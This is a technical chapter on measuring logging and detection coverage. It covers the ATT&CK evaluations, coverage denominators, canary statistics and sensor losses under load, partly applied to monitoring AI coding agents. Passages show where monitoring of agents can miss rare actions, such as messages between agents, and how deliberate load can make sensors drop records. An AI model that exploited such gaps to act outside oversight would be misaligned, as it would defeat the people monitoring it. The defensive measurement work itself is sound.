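Companies that buy security products are more likely to see results from MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018. MITRE's staff imitate a known group of attackers, and note what each commercial product reports at every small step, or substep, of the attack. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, explain the categories that MITRE used in the 2022 round:

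- None: the product had no data showing that the substep happened.
- Telemetry: the product recorded the substep but didn't identify it as malicious.
- General: the product flagged the substep as malicious, without explaining why or how the attacker did it.
- Tactic: the product also identified the attacker's objective.
- Technique: the product identified both the objective and the method.

MITRE called the General, Tactic and Technique results "analytic coverage", and those results plus the Telemetry results "visibility". A substep could also have a label showing that the alert was delayed or appeared only after someone changed the product's configuration.

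The headline result depends heavily on which category is counted. Shen and colleagues point out that the security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across the 20 steps of the 2020 round. Those steps contained 174 substeps, of which CrowdStrike's product missed 22. It recorded the other 152 but raised no alert for 88 of them. The same test could therefore give a score of 20 out of 20 for steps detected, 152 out of 174 for substeps recorded, or 64 out of 174 for substeps that raised an alert.

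MITRE removed the Telemetry category in the 2024 round. The security company WithSecure welcomed this, because vendors could no longer present tens of thousands of raw events as evidence that their products detect attacks. ESET, another vendor, argued that analysts need only enough coverage to trigger a response, and that most of the substeps its product missed would have given them little useful information. This argument is reasonable for alerts, although ESET has an interest in making it. It is weaker for investigations, because after an alert, people search the raw records to find out what else the intruder did.

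In December 2025, MITRE announced that its latest round gave priority to "high-fidelity alerts". According to Sophos, a vendor that took part, the 2025 categories were Technique, Tactic, General, None and Not Assessed. None now meant that the product raised no alert, even if it had recorded the substep. An alert is still evidence that a product observed the substep, so the newer results can give a minimum for telemetry coverage, but not the actual figure.

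Sophos reports that its product raised alerts for all 90 substeps in 2025, and reached the Technique level for 86. According to a footnote, these figures come from the "configuration change" run. IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR*, a German trade article, explains that a detection that appears only after such a change shows that the vendor can set up its product to detect an attack it already knows about, but not that the product would have detected the attack in its original configuration. The article also warns against comparing results from different years, because MITRE has rebuilt its measures several times.

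Some other tests still score telemetry separately. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing organisation, runs an attack in 14 stages and distinguishes immediate alerts from evidence that an analyst would have to look for. It names only the products it certifies, so the public results leave out those that did badly. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reported that CrowdStrike, Sophos and other vendors had joined a programme run by the British company SE Labs, while MITRE's evaluations were facing changes.

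### Scoring partial, late and inconclusive results

Along with the events they expect, the engineers should write down in advance the fields they require, the agent that the record should name, and two time limits. The deadline is the latest time at which the record would still be useful for a quick response. The cut-off is when they stop looking. With a deadline of one minute and a cut-off of one hour, they could score a file write like this:

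| What the engineers find | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete record that names the right agent, within a minute | Recorded |
| A record without the file path | Partial: fidelity |
| A record that names only the shared account | Partial: linkage |
| A complete record after ten minutes | Late |
| The file on disk, but no record after an hour | Missing |
| No file on disk, or a search tool that wasn't working | Inconclusive |

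Testers should state what is missing when they call a result "partial", because they use the word in different ways. In Secureworks' sample results, it described a single test that didn't meet all of its criteria. *Detection Levels Definitions*, a glossary from the security-testing company NetSPI, defines it as logs or alerts appearing for only part of the environment or only some variations of the test. NetSPI also scores logging, detection and alerts separately.

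A partial record should pass or fail separately for each purpose, rather than earn half a point. A record without the file path fails if the engineers need to know which file the agent changed, but it might pass if they only need to count how many files the agent wrote.

A late record passes if it is only needed for an investigation the following week, but fails if a system needs it to stop an agent within a minute. The engineers should keep the measured delay so they can apply a different deadline later. If a record arrives after the cut-off, they should change its score from Missing to Late. If this happens often, the cut-off is too short. When they fix a fault and repeat the test, they should keep both results, because the original failure shows what the system was missing until the repair.

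Before scoring a record as missing, testers should perform another action that the system normally records and search for its record in the same way. If that record is missing too, the search or the pipeline may have failed, so the result isn't evidence of a gap specific to the tested action. Testers may also need a different test. For instance, to find out whether a recorder captures `exit`, they could look for the exit record directly instead of comparing two programs that both exit.

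Inconclusive results count as neither passes nor failures. The engineers should report how many there were and why, and keep them separate from tests that nobody ran. Leaving inconclusive results out of the score is risky if the sensor caused them. For example, if a faulty sensor sometimes freezes the machine before the agent can write its file, each freeze produces an inconclusive test, and the remaining results make the sensor look more reliable than it is. If the inconclusive results cluster on one machine or one version of the sensor, the engineers should investigate the sensor before discarding those results.

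## Coverage as a fraction and the choice of denominator

A coverage figure is a fraction whose numerator is the number of things the engineers scored as recorded and whose denominator is the number of things in the set they chose to count. The choice of set can affect the figure more than the quality of the sensors does. Coverage for the same monitoring system on the same day can correctly be calculated as 100% or 33%, depending on the set.

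### One platform, four figures

The company's agents act through four channels, so the engineers list four types of action: file writes, shell commands, web requests and messages to other agents. Each type has several implementations, or behaviourally distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an agent can write a file by using the Write tool, redirecting a shell command's output, launching a script or unpacking an archive.

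At first, the engineers test only the most obvious implementation of each type, and all four tests pass. They then list every implementation they can think of and perform each one as a canary action on a machine with a working sensor.

| Type of action | Implementations | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| File writes | 4 | 2 |
| Shell commands | 3 | 3 |
| Web requests | 5 | 1 |
| Messages to other agents | 4 | 1 |
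| Total | 16 | 7 |

Coverage by type is 4/4, or 100%, because every type has an implementation that passed. Coverage by implementation is 7/16, or 44%.

The company has 200 hosts (machines that run agents), but only 150 have sensors. Suppose the sensors all behave alike and the other 50 hosts record nothing. There are 16 × 200 = 3,200 combinations of implementation and host, of which the company records 7 × 150 = 1,050, or 33%.

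The engineers also estimate that 99% of the actions agents performed in a month were recorded. This is compatible with the 33% figure only because the agents' work is so uneven. The agents nearly always use the seven recorded implementations, and the 50 hosts without sensors are standby machines that do less than 1% of the work. If those hosts did a quarter of the work, coverage by volume couldn't exceed 75%.

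Even with the set fixed, the engineers have to decide how to count. If a type counts as covered only when every implementation of it is recorded, coverage by type falls from 100% to 25%, since only shell commands qualify. If they average the share of implementations recorded for each of the four types, they get 49% instead of 44%, because web requests, which had low coverage, no longer count for more than the other types.

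### Counting technique tags

Security teams usually count ATT&CK techniques. They tag each detection rule with the technique it is meant to detect, and treat a technique as covered if at least one rule has its tag. They often show the result as a heatmap with covered techniques in green. The company got its 100% the same way, except that it counted test results instead of rules.

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues applied it to the rules of three commercial products and to Sigma, a public collection of rules in a vendor-neutral format. They used the rules as they stood in October 2022 and a version of ATT&CK with 191 techniques, leaving out sub-techniques.

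| Ruleset | Tagged rules | Techniques with a rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

These figures weight all rules equally. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted system programs, while roughly a tenth of techniques had a single rule. Analysts would also probably ignore many of the rules on a busy day. When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules the vendor had rated high risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black didn't publish risk ratings.

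A target of 100% is not sensible either. Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any commercial product, in most cases for good reason. For 21 of them, the known detection methods were ineffective, often because they would produce too many false alarms. Eight involved behaviour on other organisations' platforms, such as searching social media for information about the victim. A sensor on a company's laptops cannot record an attacker reading the company's social media page, so including that behaviour in the sensor's denominator makes little sense.

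Some studies therefore count only the techniques relevant to each organisation. Markovic (2026), in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*, reports on research into 14,652 detections that found gaps in one in three relevant techniques, which implies that about two thirds had no gap. The figures are much lower when measured against the whole of ATT&CK. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* gives an average of 21%, from a study by the security company CardinalOps. (A SIEM, or security information and event management system, combines a searchable store with detection rules.) The studies may differ in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the denominator. A company can raise its score by deciding that the techniques it fails to detect are irrelevant, so it should settle the list before it looks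 at the results.

The denominator also changes when MITRE adds techniques to ATT&CK. The October 2026 release has 227 techniques. If Carbon Black's rules hadn't changed and the 105 techniques they covered were all still in the catalogue, its coverage would have fallen from 55% to 46%.

The tags themselves are unreliable. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique tag. Across all the threats, the products agreed on 37 of 296 tags, or 12.5%.

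Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two rules about the same hacking group may detect different things the group does. However, products also tag the same behaviour differently. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for suspicious uses of `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses, and the rules matched almost the same command lines. Elastic tagged the behaviour as a way of controlling a compromised machine, and Splunk tagged it as a way of stealing data. Both tags are reasonable, but the same record would turn a different square green on each company's heatmap. Two products that each cover half of ATT&CK may therefore detect much the same attacks under different names.

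The best argument for counting techniques is that the list comes from outside the company. An engineer listing attacks from memory will probably leave out the ones that nobody at the company monitors, whereas a published catalogue includes them. An empty column on a heatmap is a useful warning, but a green square is much weaker evidence, and people outside the field often misread it. Staff at a firm that assesses companies' cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that some customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure".

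### Counting data sources

A tag count describes rules, so it can be low even when the telemetry is good. Infosecurity Magazine's *Study Reveals Alarming Gap in SIEM Detection of Adversary Techniques* describes an earlier CardinalOps study, from 2023, in which the rules in the SIEMs examined could detect 24% of ATT&CK techniques, but the data those SIEMs already collected could potentially cover 94%.

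The 94% is closer to a measure of telemetry coverage, but "potentially" is an important qualification. Such a count starts from a table of which data sources can help detect which techniques, and gives a company credit for a technique if it collects a suitable source. TrustedSec's *Building a Detection Foundation* ranks sources by how many techniques they can help detect. Records of new processes come first, with 452 techniques (a number that must include sub-techniques), followed by records of executed commands, with 209. A company could therefore claim partial credit for hundreds of techniques just by turning on process logging.

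This credit is often too generous. In the hidden-file test, a log of new processes would show the hidden directory being created but not the file inside it, because only `mkdir` starts a process. TrustedSec also points out that process records are much less useful without the full command line.

DeTT&CT, from the cyber defence team at the Dutch bank Rabobank, can reveal this problem. A SANS scorecard based on it rates the quality of each data source, along with visibility and detection. A company that collected process records from every machine but lost their command lines would have the data source but little visibility of techniques that depend on command-line details.

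Users don't always apply the whole scheme. Black Lantern Security's *Mapping Windows Audit Log Settings to MITRE Data Sources for Rabobank-CDC DeTT&CT* shows how to draw an ATT&CK map from data sources alone, leaving out data quality, visibility and detections. Analysts also have to match Windows logs to DeTT&CT's data sources by hand. The post presents the map as a simple first input to a risk assessment, which is a fair use, but the map is not a record of what the company can see.

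DeTT&CT's visibility scores are judgements rather than measurements, and a score of 2 out of 4 doesn't mean that half of all actions leave a record. Anyone who turns the scores into a percentage has to choose a passing score. Suppose ten techniques score 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Coverage is 100% if any visibility counts, and 40% if a technique needs at least a 3 to count.

Counting data sources takes little effort because nobody has to perform any actions, and it can reveal very large gaps. The German client whose logs never reached its monitoring team would have failed such a check at once if someone had looked for the logs in the store instead of asking whether they existed. The Western Australian Government's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* is a self-assessment of this kind. It lists the highest-priority data sources, and organisations are meant to make sure they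 have telemetry and detection rules for each.

### A list of 85 monitoring items

Another way to build a denominator is to start from real attacks and list what a monitoring system would have needed to record. Wang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection*, collected 260 reports on sophisticated attacks and 7,098 shorter attack cases. They used the language model GPT-3.5 to break each account into steps, identify each step's effect on the system, and name the item to monitor. If an attacker ran a PowerShell script, for instance, the effect was that a program ran, and the item was process creation. This produced 85 items, including file deletions, logins and changes to firewall rules.

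They then compared five Linux monitoring tools with the list. Auditd collects Linux Audit's records, and Auditbeat is Elastic's security-oriented extension of it. eAudit is an academic system that observes the kernel more efficiently, and FEAD is their own system, which combines existing tools and adds new monitors where those fall short.

| Tool | Items covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | 34 | 40.0% |
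| Auditd | 42 | 49.4% |
| eAudit | 48 | 56.5% |
| Auditbeat | 64 | 75.3% |
| FEAD | 71 | 83.5% |

CamFlow looks far worse here than it did in Chan and colleagues' tests, where it had an "ok" result for 32 of 44 system calls, or 73%. The tests may have used different versions of CamFlow, but their denominators differ much more. Chan and colleagues counted only system calls, which are close to what CamFlow's developers designed it to trace. The newer list includes system crashes, software installations and memory use, which don't correspond to any single system call.

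Some of the gaps on the list are important. For example, attackers can gain extra privileges by changing environment variables, named settings that programs read when they start. A shell can change these variables without making a system call, so a tool that watches only system calls misses the change. Wang and colleagues found that even Auditbeat couldn't monitor such changes. FEAD monitors them by recording the commands that users type and taking regular snapshots of the variables.

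Other gaps come from the list. At least six of the 85 items concern the Windows registry, a settings database that Linux doesn't have, but all the tools in the comparison ran on Linux. If none of the tools received credit for those six items, removing them would raise auditd's coverage to 42/79, or 53%, and FEAD's to 71/79, or 90%. Each item also has the same weight, so recording changes in file size adds as much to the score as recording that someone gained administrator privileges.

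FEAD leads partly because Wang and colleagues built it to cover items on their own list. The scores also seem to describe what each tool can monitor, since the paper doesn't report performing 85 actions and checking whether each was recorded. They are useful for choosing a tool, but a company that installs Auditbeat shouldn't assume that it now records 75% of what matters.

### Counting implementations

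A green square for a technique on a heatmap might mean that a company can detect one way of carrying it out or all of them. In September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense published a method for telling these cases apart. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains the method using the example of an attacker who creates a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a chosen time. The attacker could use PowerShell, run `schtasks.exe`, supply a task definition in a file, or edit the registry directly. Each route produces the same result but leaves different records.

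If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, the implementation coverage is 2/8. Feffer writes this as a fraction, which is a good habit because "25%" would not show how many implementations are on the list.

The Center built an Implementation Catalog to get the denominators. It started with the examples in ATT&CK and the tests in Atomic Red Team, and used a language model to break them down into steps and interactions with the operating system. Two examples should count as one implementation if they differ only in the attacker's choice of file name, and as separate implementations if they use different parts of the operating system.

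The Center also built a Detection Coverage Calculator, which takes rules in the Sigma format and works out which implementations they can detect. It finds the log fields each rule depends on and compares them with a map of which fields in the Windows Security log, or the log of Microsoft's free Sysmon sensor, reflect which interactions with the system. It outputs a spreadsheet of implementation coverage, with two further scores for rule quality.

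One of these scores, robustness, measures how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal the rule relies on. The other, precision, measures how well the signal separates attacks from ordinary activity. A rule that looks for a scheduled task with the name of known malware is precise but not robust, because the attacker can rename the task. A rule that fires whenever anyone creates a scheduled task would be harder to avoid but would also fire on a lot of ordinary administration.

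The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried the method on 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs and concluded that the depth and quality of coverage could not be judged from the rules' ATT&CK tags. In a follow-up on Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government has linked to China, it found that technique coverage could be high even when implementation coverage had gaps and robustness and precision were weak.

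This is a clear improvement on counting tags, but the calculator works from the text of the rules. It doesn't perform any actions or search any store, so if a company's forwarder has been down for a month, its rules will get the same score as before. The calculator can show which implementations the rules would detect if the telemetry arrived, but a canary test of each implementation is still needed to find out whether the telemetry arrives.

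The count also depends on where the analyst draws the line between implementations. In the company's example, web requests have five implementations, one of which the sensor records. If another engineer treated the four unrecorded ones as variations on a single method, the total would fall from 16 implementations to 13, and coverage would rise from 44% to 54% with no change to the sensors. Publishing the list with the percentage makes such disagreements visible. However, no list can include an implementation that nobody has thought of, so even 16/16 would leave some routes untested.

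The number of implementations is probably the most useful denominator for someone who has to repair the system, because each failed test identifies a specific action that left no record. It also required the company to run 16 tests instead of four. Measuring how reliably each implementation leaves a record would take many more, because one passed test is consistent with a wide range of recording rates.

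### Counting hosts

All of the company's 16 tests could pass on one machine while another had no sensor. Counting the hosts that have sensors reveals this gap. Host coverage is also often the easiest figure to act on, because an engineer can take the list of 50 hosts without sensors and start installing sensors on them.

The numerator should be the number of hosts that passed a canary test, since a host with an installed sensor may still have no events in the store, as with the computer Nagar described. The denominator usually comes from an inventory, so a machine missing from it doesn't lower the score.

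Short-lived machines make the count harder. If each agent gets a new sandbox that lasts ten minutes, the company may use thousands of hosts in a day, and a count taken at noon is not very informative. The company could count hours of operation instead. Coverage of containers is also often weak. CardinalOps found in 2023 that only 32% of SIEMs tracked them, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Multiplying the two shares, as in 7/16 × 150/200, is valid only if every host with a sensor records the same seven implementations. If 30 of the 150 ran an older sensor that recorded only six, the company would record 7 × 120 + 6 × 30 = 1,020 of the 3,200 combinations, or 32%. The difference is small here, but it could be large if the older sensor missed most of the seven. The engineers can check whether hosts differ by running the tests on a few of each kind.

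### Volume, and OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI stated that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, meaning the work that coding agents do inside the company. Like the 99% in the example, this figure measures coverage by volume. Monitoring normally means more than recording, but a monitor can't examine traffic unless some record of it exists. At least 99.9% of the traffic should therefore have been recorded, at the level of detail that the monitor received.

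Volume is a sensible denominator for many purposes. It gives most weight to what the agents do most, so it is a good guide to how often ordinary work will be missing from the log. It also prevents a company from earning a high score by putting sensors on hundreds of idle machines. A figure as high as 99.9% also rules out some failures. If one team accounted for 5% of the traffic and had no monitoring, the total could not exceed 95%.

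It is possible to say exactly how much a volume figure guarantees about one kind of action. Let $V$ be the share of all traffic that is recorded, $w$ the share of traffic made up of that kind of action, and $r$ the share of those actions that are recorded. The unrecorded actions of that kind are $w(1-r)$ of all traffic. They can't exceed the total unrecorded traffic, which is $1-V$. Therefore

$$r\geq 1-\frac{1-V}{w}$$

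For $V$ = 99.9%, this gives:

| Share of all traffic | Minimum share recorded |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 90% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% or less | No guarantee |

A kind of action that makes up less than 0.1% of the traffic could be entirely missing from the record, and total coverage would still be 99.9%. Many of the actions investigators care about most are probably this rare. Suppose the company's agents perform a million actions in a month, and 20 of these are messages that one agent leaves for another in a shared file. These messages make up 0.002% of the traffic, so recording all or none of them would make no visible difference to the figure.

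The reason the last 0.1% is missing therefore matters. If records disappear at random, for example because of brief network faults, a rare action is about as likely to be recorded as a common one, and 99.9% is a good estimate for both. If the missing traffic all comes from one old tool or one unusual kind of sandbox, the recording rate for that tool or sandbox is zero, even though the overall figure is still 99.9%. A company that publishes a volume figure could make it much more informative by adding a sentence describing the unmonitored traffic.

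Coverage also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a company has 1,000 agent sessions in a day and monitors 999 of them. The unmonitored session runs for many hours and produces a tenth of all the agents' text. Coverage is 99.9% by session but 90% by amount of text.

Finally, the denominator has to come from a source other than the log being measured. If engineers use the total traffic in the log, a session that never reached the log is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage will be close to 100% however much was lost. A company that runs its own models can get the total from its model servers, because an agent can't take its next step without sending a request to the model, and the servers can count these requests independently of the harness.

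This count leaves out agents that use another company's model, and it counts requests rather than their effects. An agent can make one tool call that launches a script, and the script can write a thousand files without calling the model again. The company would then have monitored every request the agent made, but it might have recorded none of the file writes.

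## Estimating how reliably a tested channel records

If a system loses one file write in ten, ten test writes will still all turn up in the store about a third of the time, so that result doesn't establish a recording rate of 100%. To find out how often a channel leaves a usable record, engineers have to repeat the canary action many times and work out which recording rates fit the results.

Let $r$ be the recording rate and $q=1-r$ the loss rate. If the engineers perform $n$ canary actions and find $x$ of the records, the natural estimate of $r$ is $x/n$. The usual margin of error comes from the binomial model, which assumes that each canary has the same chance of leaving a record and that the result of one has no effect on the others.

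### What a clean run rules out

If a channel loses a fraction $q$ of its records, the chance that all $n$ canaries leave a record is $(1-q)^n$. At a 5% loss rate, a test with 20 canaries will therefore miss the fault with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

The same expression gives the highest loss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run. Setting $(1-q)^n$ equal to 0.05 and solving for $q$ gives

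$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a channel passes 300 tests without a failure, engineers can use an approximation called the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that it loses no more than about 1% of its records.

| Canaries, all recorded | Highest loss rate at 95% confidence | Chance of missing a 5% loss | Chance of missing a 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 82% |
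| 60 | 5% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | Under 0.001% | 5% |

Here, 95% confidence means that if the true loss rate were 1% or more, the channel would record all 300 canaries at most 5% of the time. The probability that the loss rate is below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how reliable the channel seemed before the test.

The limit is also not an estimate of the loss. Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of them look more common than they are. Likewise, a limit of 26% after ten canaries were all recorded reflects the small size of the test and is not evidence of a fault in the channel.

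The rule also works for subgroups, using each subgroup's own sample size. If the engineers divide 300 canaries equally among four channels, each channel gets 75, and its limit is about 4%. They can replace 0.05 in the formula to use a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the limit after 300 passes is 1.5%.

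Tighter limits require more canaries. A company that wanted to support a recording rate of 99.9% with canaries alone would need about 3,000 in a row without a loss.

### When some canaries fail

The Wald interval, which many introductory textbooks teach, is $x/n$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for recording rates. After 300 passes out of 300, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the test had ruled out any loss.

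*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compares the alternatives. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, guarantees at least the stated confidence but is usually wider than necessary. Wilson's interval is a compromise and has a simple formula. With $\hat r=x/n$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat r+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

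If 294 of 300 canaries leave a record, the estimated loss rate is 2%. Wilson's interval for the loss rate is 0.9% to 4.3%, and the exact interval is 0.7% to 4.3%. The difference is too small to affect a decision about whether to repair a sensor. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) recommends an adjusted form of Wilson's interval, especially for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1, where most recording rates should be.

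To get one figure for several channels, the engineers can multiply each channel's recording rate $r_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and add up the results:

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

The weights add up to 1. If they are shares of all actions, $R$ estimates coverage by volume, and other weights answer other questions. Suppose the engineers test the most common implementation on each channel and use its recording rate for the whole channel:

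| Channel | Share of actions | Canaries recorded | Recording rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File writes | 60% | 300 of 300 | 100% |
| Shell commands | 30% | 297 of 300 | 99% |
| Web requests | 9.9% | 285 of 300 | 95% |
| Messages to other agents | 0.1% | 10 of 20 | 50% |

The weighted total is 99.2%, although the system loses half of the messages. The engineers should publish the four rates next to the total.

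The total also needs a margin of error. Much of the uncertainty comes from file writes, even though all 300 canaries in that channel were recorded. The channel could still have a loss rate of 1%, which would lower the total by 0.6 percentage points. For a cautious lower limit on the total, the engineers can calculate each channel's lower limit at 98.75% confidence and use those four figures in the sum. Each limit has at most a 1.25% chance of being too high, so the chance that any of them is too high is at most 5%.

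### Canaries that pass or fail together

All of these calculations assume that the canaries are independent. The quickest way to perform 300 canary actions is to run a loop on one machine, but this can break that assumption. Claude Code sends its log in five-second batches by default, so a fast loop could put all 300 entries in one or two batches. Entries in the same batch would be delivered or lost together, and the engineers would have tested one or two deliveries rather than 300.

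A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If canaries go out in groups of $m$, and the correlation between results in the same group is $\rho$, then $n$ canaries are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 300 canaries in 30 bursts of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the test is worth about 55 independent canaries. The limit on the loss rate after a clean run rises from 1% to more than 5%.

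Testing from one host has a similar effect. If 15 of the company's 150 hosts with sensors had a broken one, engineers who ran all 300 canaries on one randomly chosen host would have a 90% chance of choosing a working sensor and seeing no failures. If they instead spread the same 300 canaries across 30 randomly chosen hosts, ten on each, the chance of missing every broken sensor would be about 3%.

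Engineers should spread canaries over hosts, sensor versions and times of day. Random times are safer than regular ones, because a canary sent at 2 a.m. every night might always coincide with a backup or always miss it. If the canaries have to go out in groups, counting groups is more honest than counting individual canaries.

### Losses under load

The share of events a sensor records also depends on how busy the machine is. In a simple model, a sensor that can process 100,000 events a second keeps up with a quiet machine. If programs start producing 300,000 events a second, the backlog grows by 200,000 a second, and a queue with room for a million events fills in five seconds. After that, the sensor loses two out of every three new events. A larger queue would take longer to fill, but the sensor would then lose events at the same rate.

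Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, measured such losses in four Linux recording tools. To know how many system calls should appear in the record, they used two simple programs whose calls they could predict. One was postmark, a file benchmark that imitates a mail server by creating and deleting many files. The other was a script that repeatedly started a small program. They tried every relevant setting and kept the ones that gave the best performance. If a tool lost records, they inserted pauses into the benchmark until the tool could keep up.

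| Tool | Records lost on unmodified postmark | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | About 66% | 16 times before it captured everything |
| ProvBPF, a research recorder | About 98% | Roughly 100 times before it captured a substantial share |
| Sysdig, a widely used open-source tool | Some | About 3 times before it captured everything |
| Auditd | None | Auditd itself slowed the benchmark about 8 times |

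Auditd also made the process-starting script run about five times slower. It seemed to avoid losing records by making programs wait until it could catch up. An administrator can limit how long programs wait for space in the audit queue, so the queue can still overflow and lose records in other auditd setups.

These were single-threaded programs on a small computer. On a 12-core machine, Sekar and colleagues ran several copies of each benchmark at once, and sysdig lost over 95% of events in the worst case. It lost almost nothing while the machine compiled the Linux kernel, because compiling uses a lot of processor time but makes relatively few system calls. The rate of recordable events is therefore a better guide than processor load to whether a sensor is losing records.

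Sekar and colleagues ran these tests to motivate their own tool, eAudit, which lost nothing on any of their benchmarks. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026), by a different group, supports their results. That group ran each tool on three workloads, including 50,000 web connections and 50,000 new processes, and compared the number of records with the known number of events. eAudit again lost none. SPADE, which gets its events from auditd, lost between 91% and 99%, and ConProv, a tool for containers, lost more than 97%.

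SPADE's result doesn't necessarily contradict auditd's clean result in the earlier study. Houssel and colleagues measured what reached SPADE's finished graph, on a different machine and with default settings, so the loss could have happened after auditd recorded the events. eAudit's task is also simpler than SPADE's because it writes out a stream of system calls without building a graph.

CamFlow lost about 95% of records in the network and file workloads but none in the process workload. A canary that started a program might therefore pass every time, even on a busy machine, while one that wrote a file would usually fail. CamFlow's loss on files was much higher than the 66% that Sekar and colleagues found. Loss rates like these depend on the combination of tool, machine and workload, so a company can't look up its own in a published table.

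Tracers also lose events in ordinary use, which is usually less intense than a benchmark. In *WOOTdroid*, Althaus, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran two system-call tracers side by side on Android phones while a script operated 100 popular apps. On average, 38% of the events that either tracer recorded were missing from the log of ftrace, Linux's built-in tracer, and 4% were missing from the log of their own. When ftrace's buffer fills, new entries silently overwrite old ones. Some of the apparent losses may be matching errors, because the logs had no unique event numbers and Althaus and colleagues had to match entries by process, type of call and arguments.

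Canaries sent at quiet times don't reveal this kind of loss. For example, the company's sensor might fall behind for 5% of the day, when agents are compiling software and unpacking archives, and lose 66% of records during those periods. If 60% of all actions happen then, the sensor loses the records of about 40% of all actions. Canaries sent at random times would give an estimate of about 3%, because few of them would fall in a busy period. Canaries sent only at night, with nothing else running, would give an estimate of zero. Sekar and colleagues point out that an intruder could also create a busy period on purpose, so that the sensor loses the records of the intruder's other actions.

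The engineers can correct for this by tying canaries to activity instead of the clock, for example by running one after every 10,000 system calls. They can also run a load test on a spare machine with the same sensor, starting 50,000 processes as fast as possible and counting the records. On a working server, this test could crowd out records of real actions.

A company might respond to overload by recording fewer kinds of event. This can stop the queue from overflowing, but every system call the narrower rules leave out then has a recording rate of zero. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* that Memcached, a common data-caching program, made more than 66,000 system calls a second on each processor core, while the link that carries Linux Audit's entries to its background program could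 handle about 32,000 small packets a second. Recording every call added up to 261% overhead. They also compared seven existing sets of audit rules with 164 published attacks on the Linux kernel, and even the best set covered an average of only 15% of the system calls in an attack.

### Drop counters and sequence numbers

Some sensors, like Linux Audit, count their own losses, which gives information about real activity that a few hundred canaries can't. According to Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events*, the sensor reads from the kernel every second the number of system calls processed and the number of times the kernel couldn't pass on an event because the buffer was full. An operator can have Falco ignore the losses, log them, raise an alert or shut down. In a sample alert, Falco had dropped one event in a second when the count was 1,181, a loss of less than 0.1%.

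A drop counter covers busy periods as well as quiet ones, and it doesn't depend on sampling. But it counts losses at only one point. Falco's count of full-buffer failures doesn't include events that the filter rejected or that a forwarder lost later. If the count is zero and canaries are still failing, the engineers should look for the fault outside the buffer.

Sequence numbers cover a longer part of the route. The sensor gives each record the next number, and a program at the store looks for gaps. If records 1,041, 1,042 and 1,045 arrive from one host, two are missing or late. This works only if the sensor assigns the number before the point where records can be lost. If it numbers events as they leave an overflowing queue, the surviving records will have no gaps. A gap also shows only when a later record arrives, so if a machine crashes, its last few records can be lost without leaving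 one. Each host needs its own series, and the program has to recognise restarts and deliberately filtered records.

When records aren't numbered, engineers can compare totals between stages. *Hybrid Hierarchical Runtime Verification for Edge-IoT Security* (2026) reports a ten-minute test of a three-stage security monitor for networked devices. The devices produced 6,872 events, but the first stage received only 6,800 because it sometimes read lines before they were complete. The second stage received all 6,800, so the whole loss, about 1%, occurred between the devices and the first stage. A test with twenty independent canaries would have had about an 81% chance of missing this loss.

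Totals are comparable only where each incoming record should produce exactly one outgoing record. The monitor's second stage took in 6,800 events and put out 6,861 records, because it forwarded some events and generated alerts from others. The extra records could have hidden a loss at that stage.

### How long an outage goes unnoticed

A channel with a 99% recording rate over a year may have steadily lost one record in a hundred, or it may have recorded everything except during one outage of about three and a half days. Steady loss is much better for an investigator because it leaves most of any one incident in the record.

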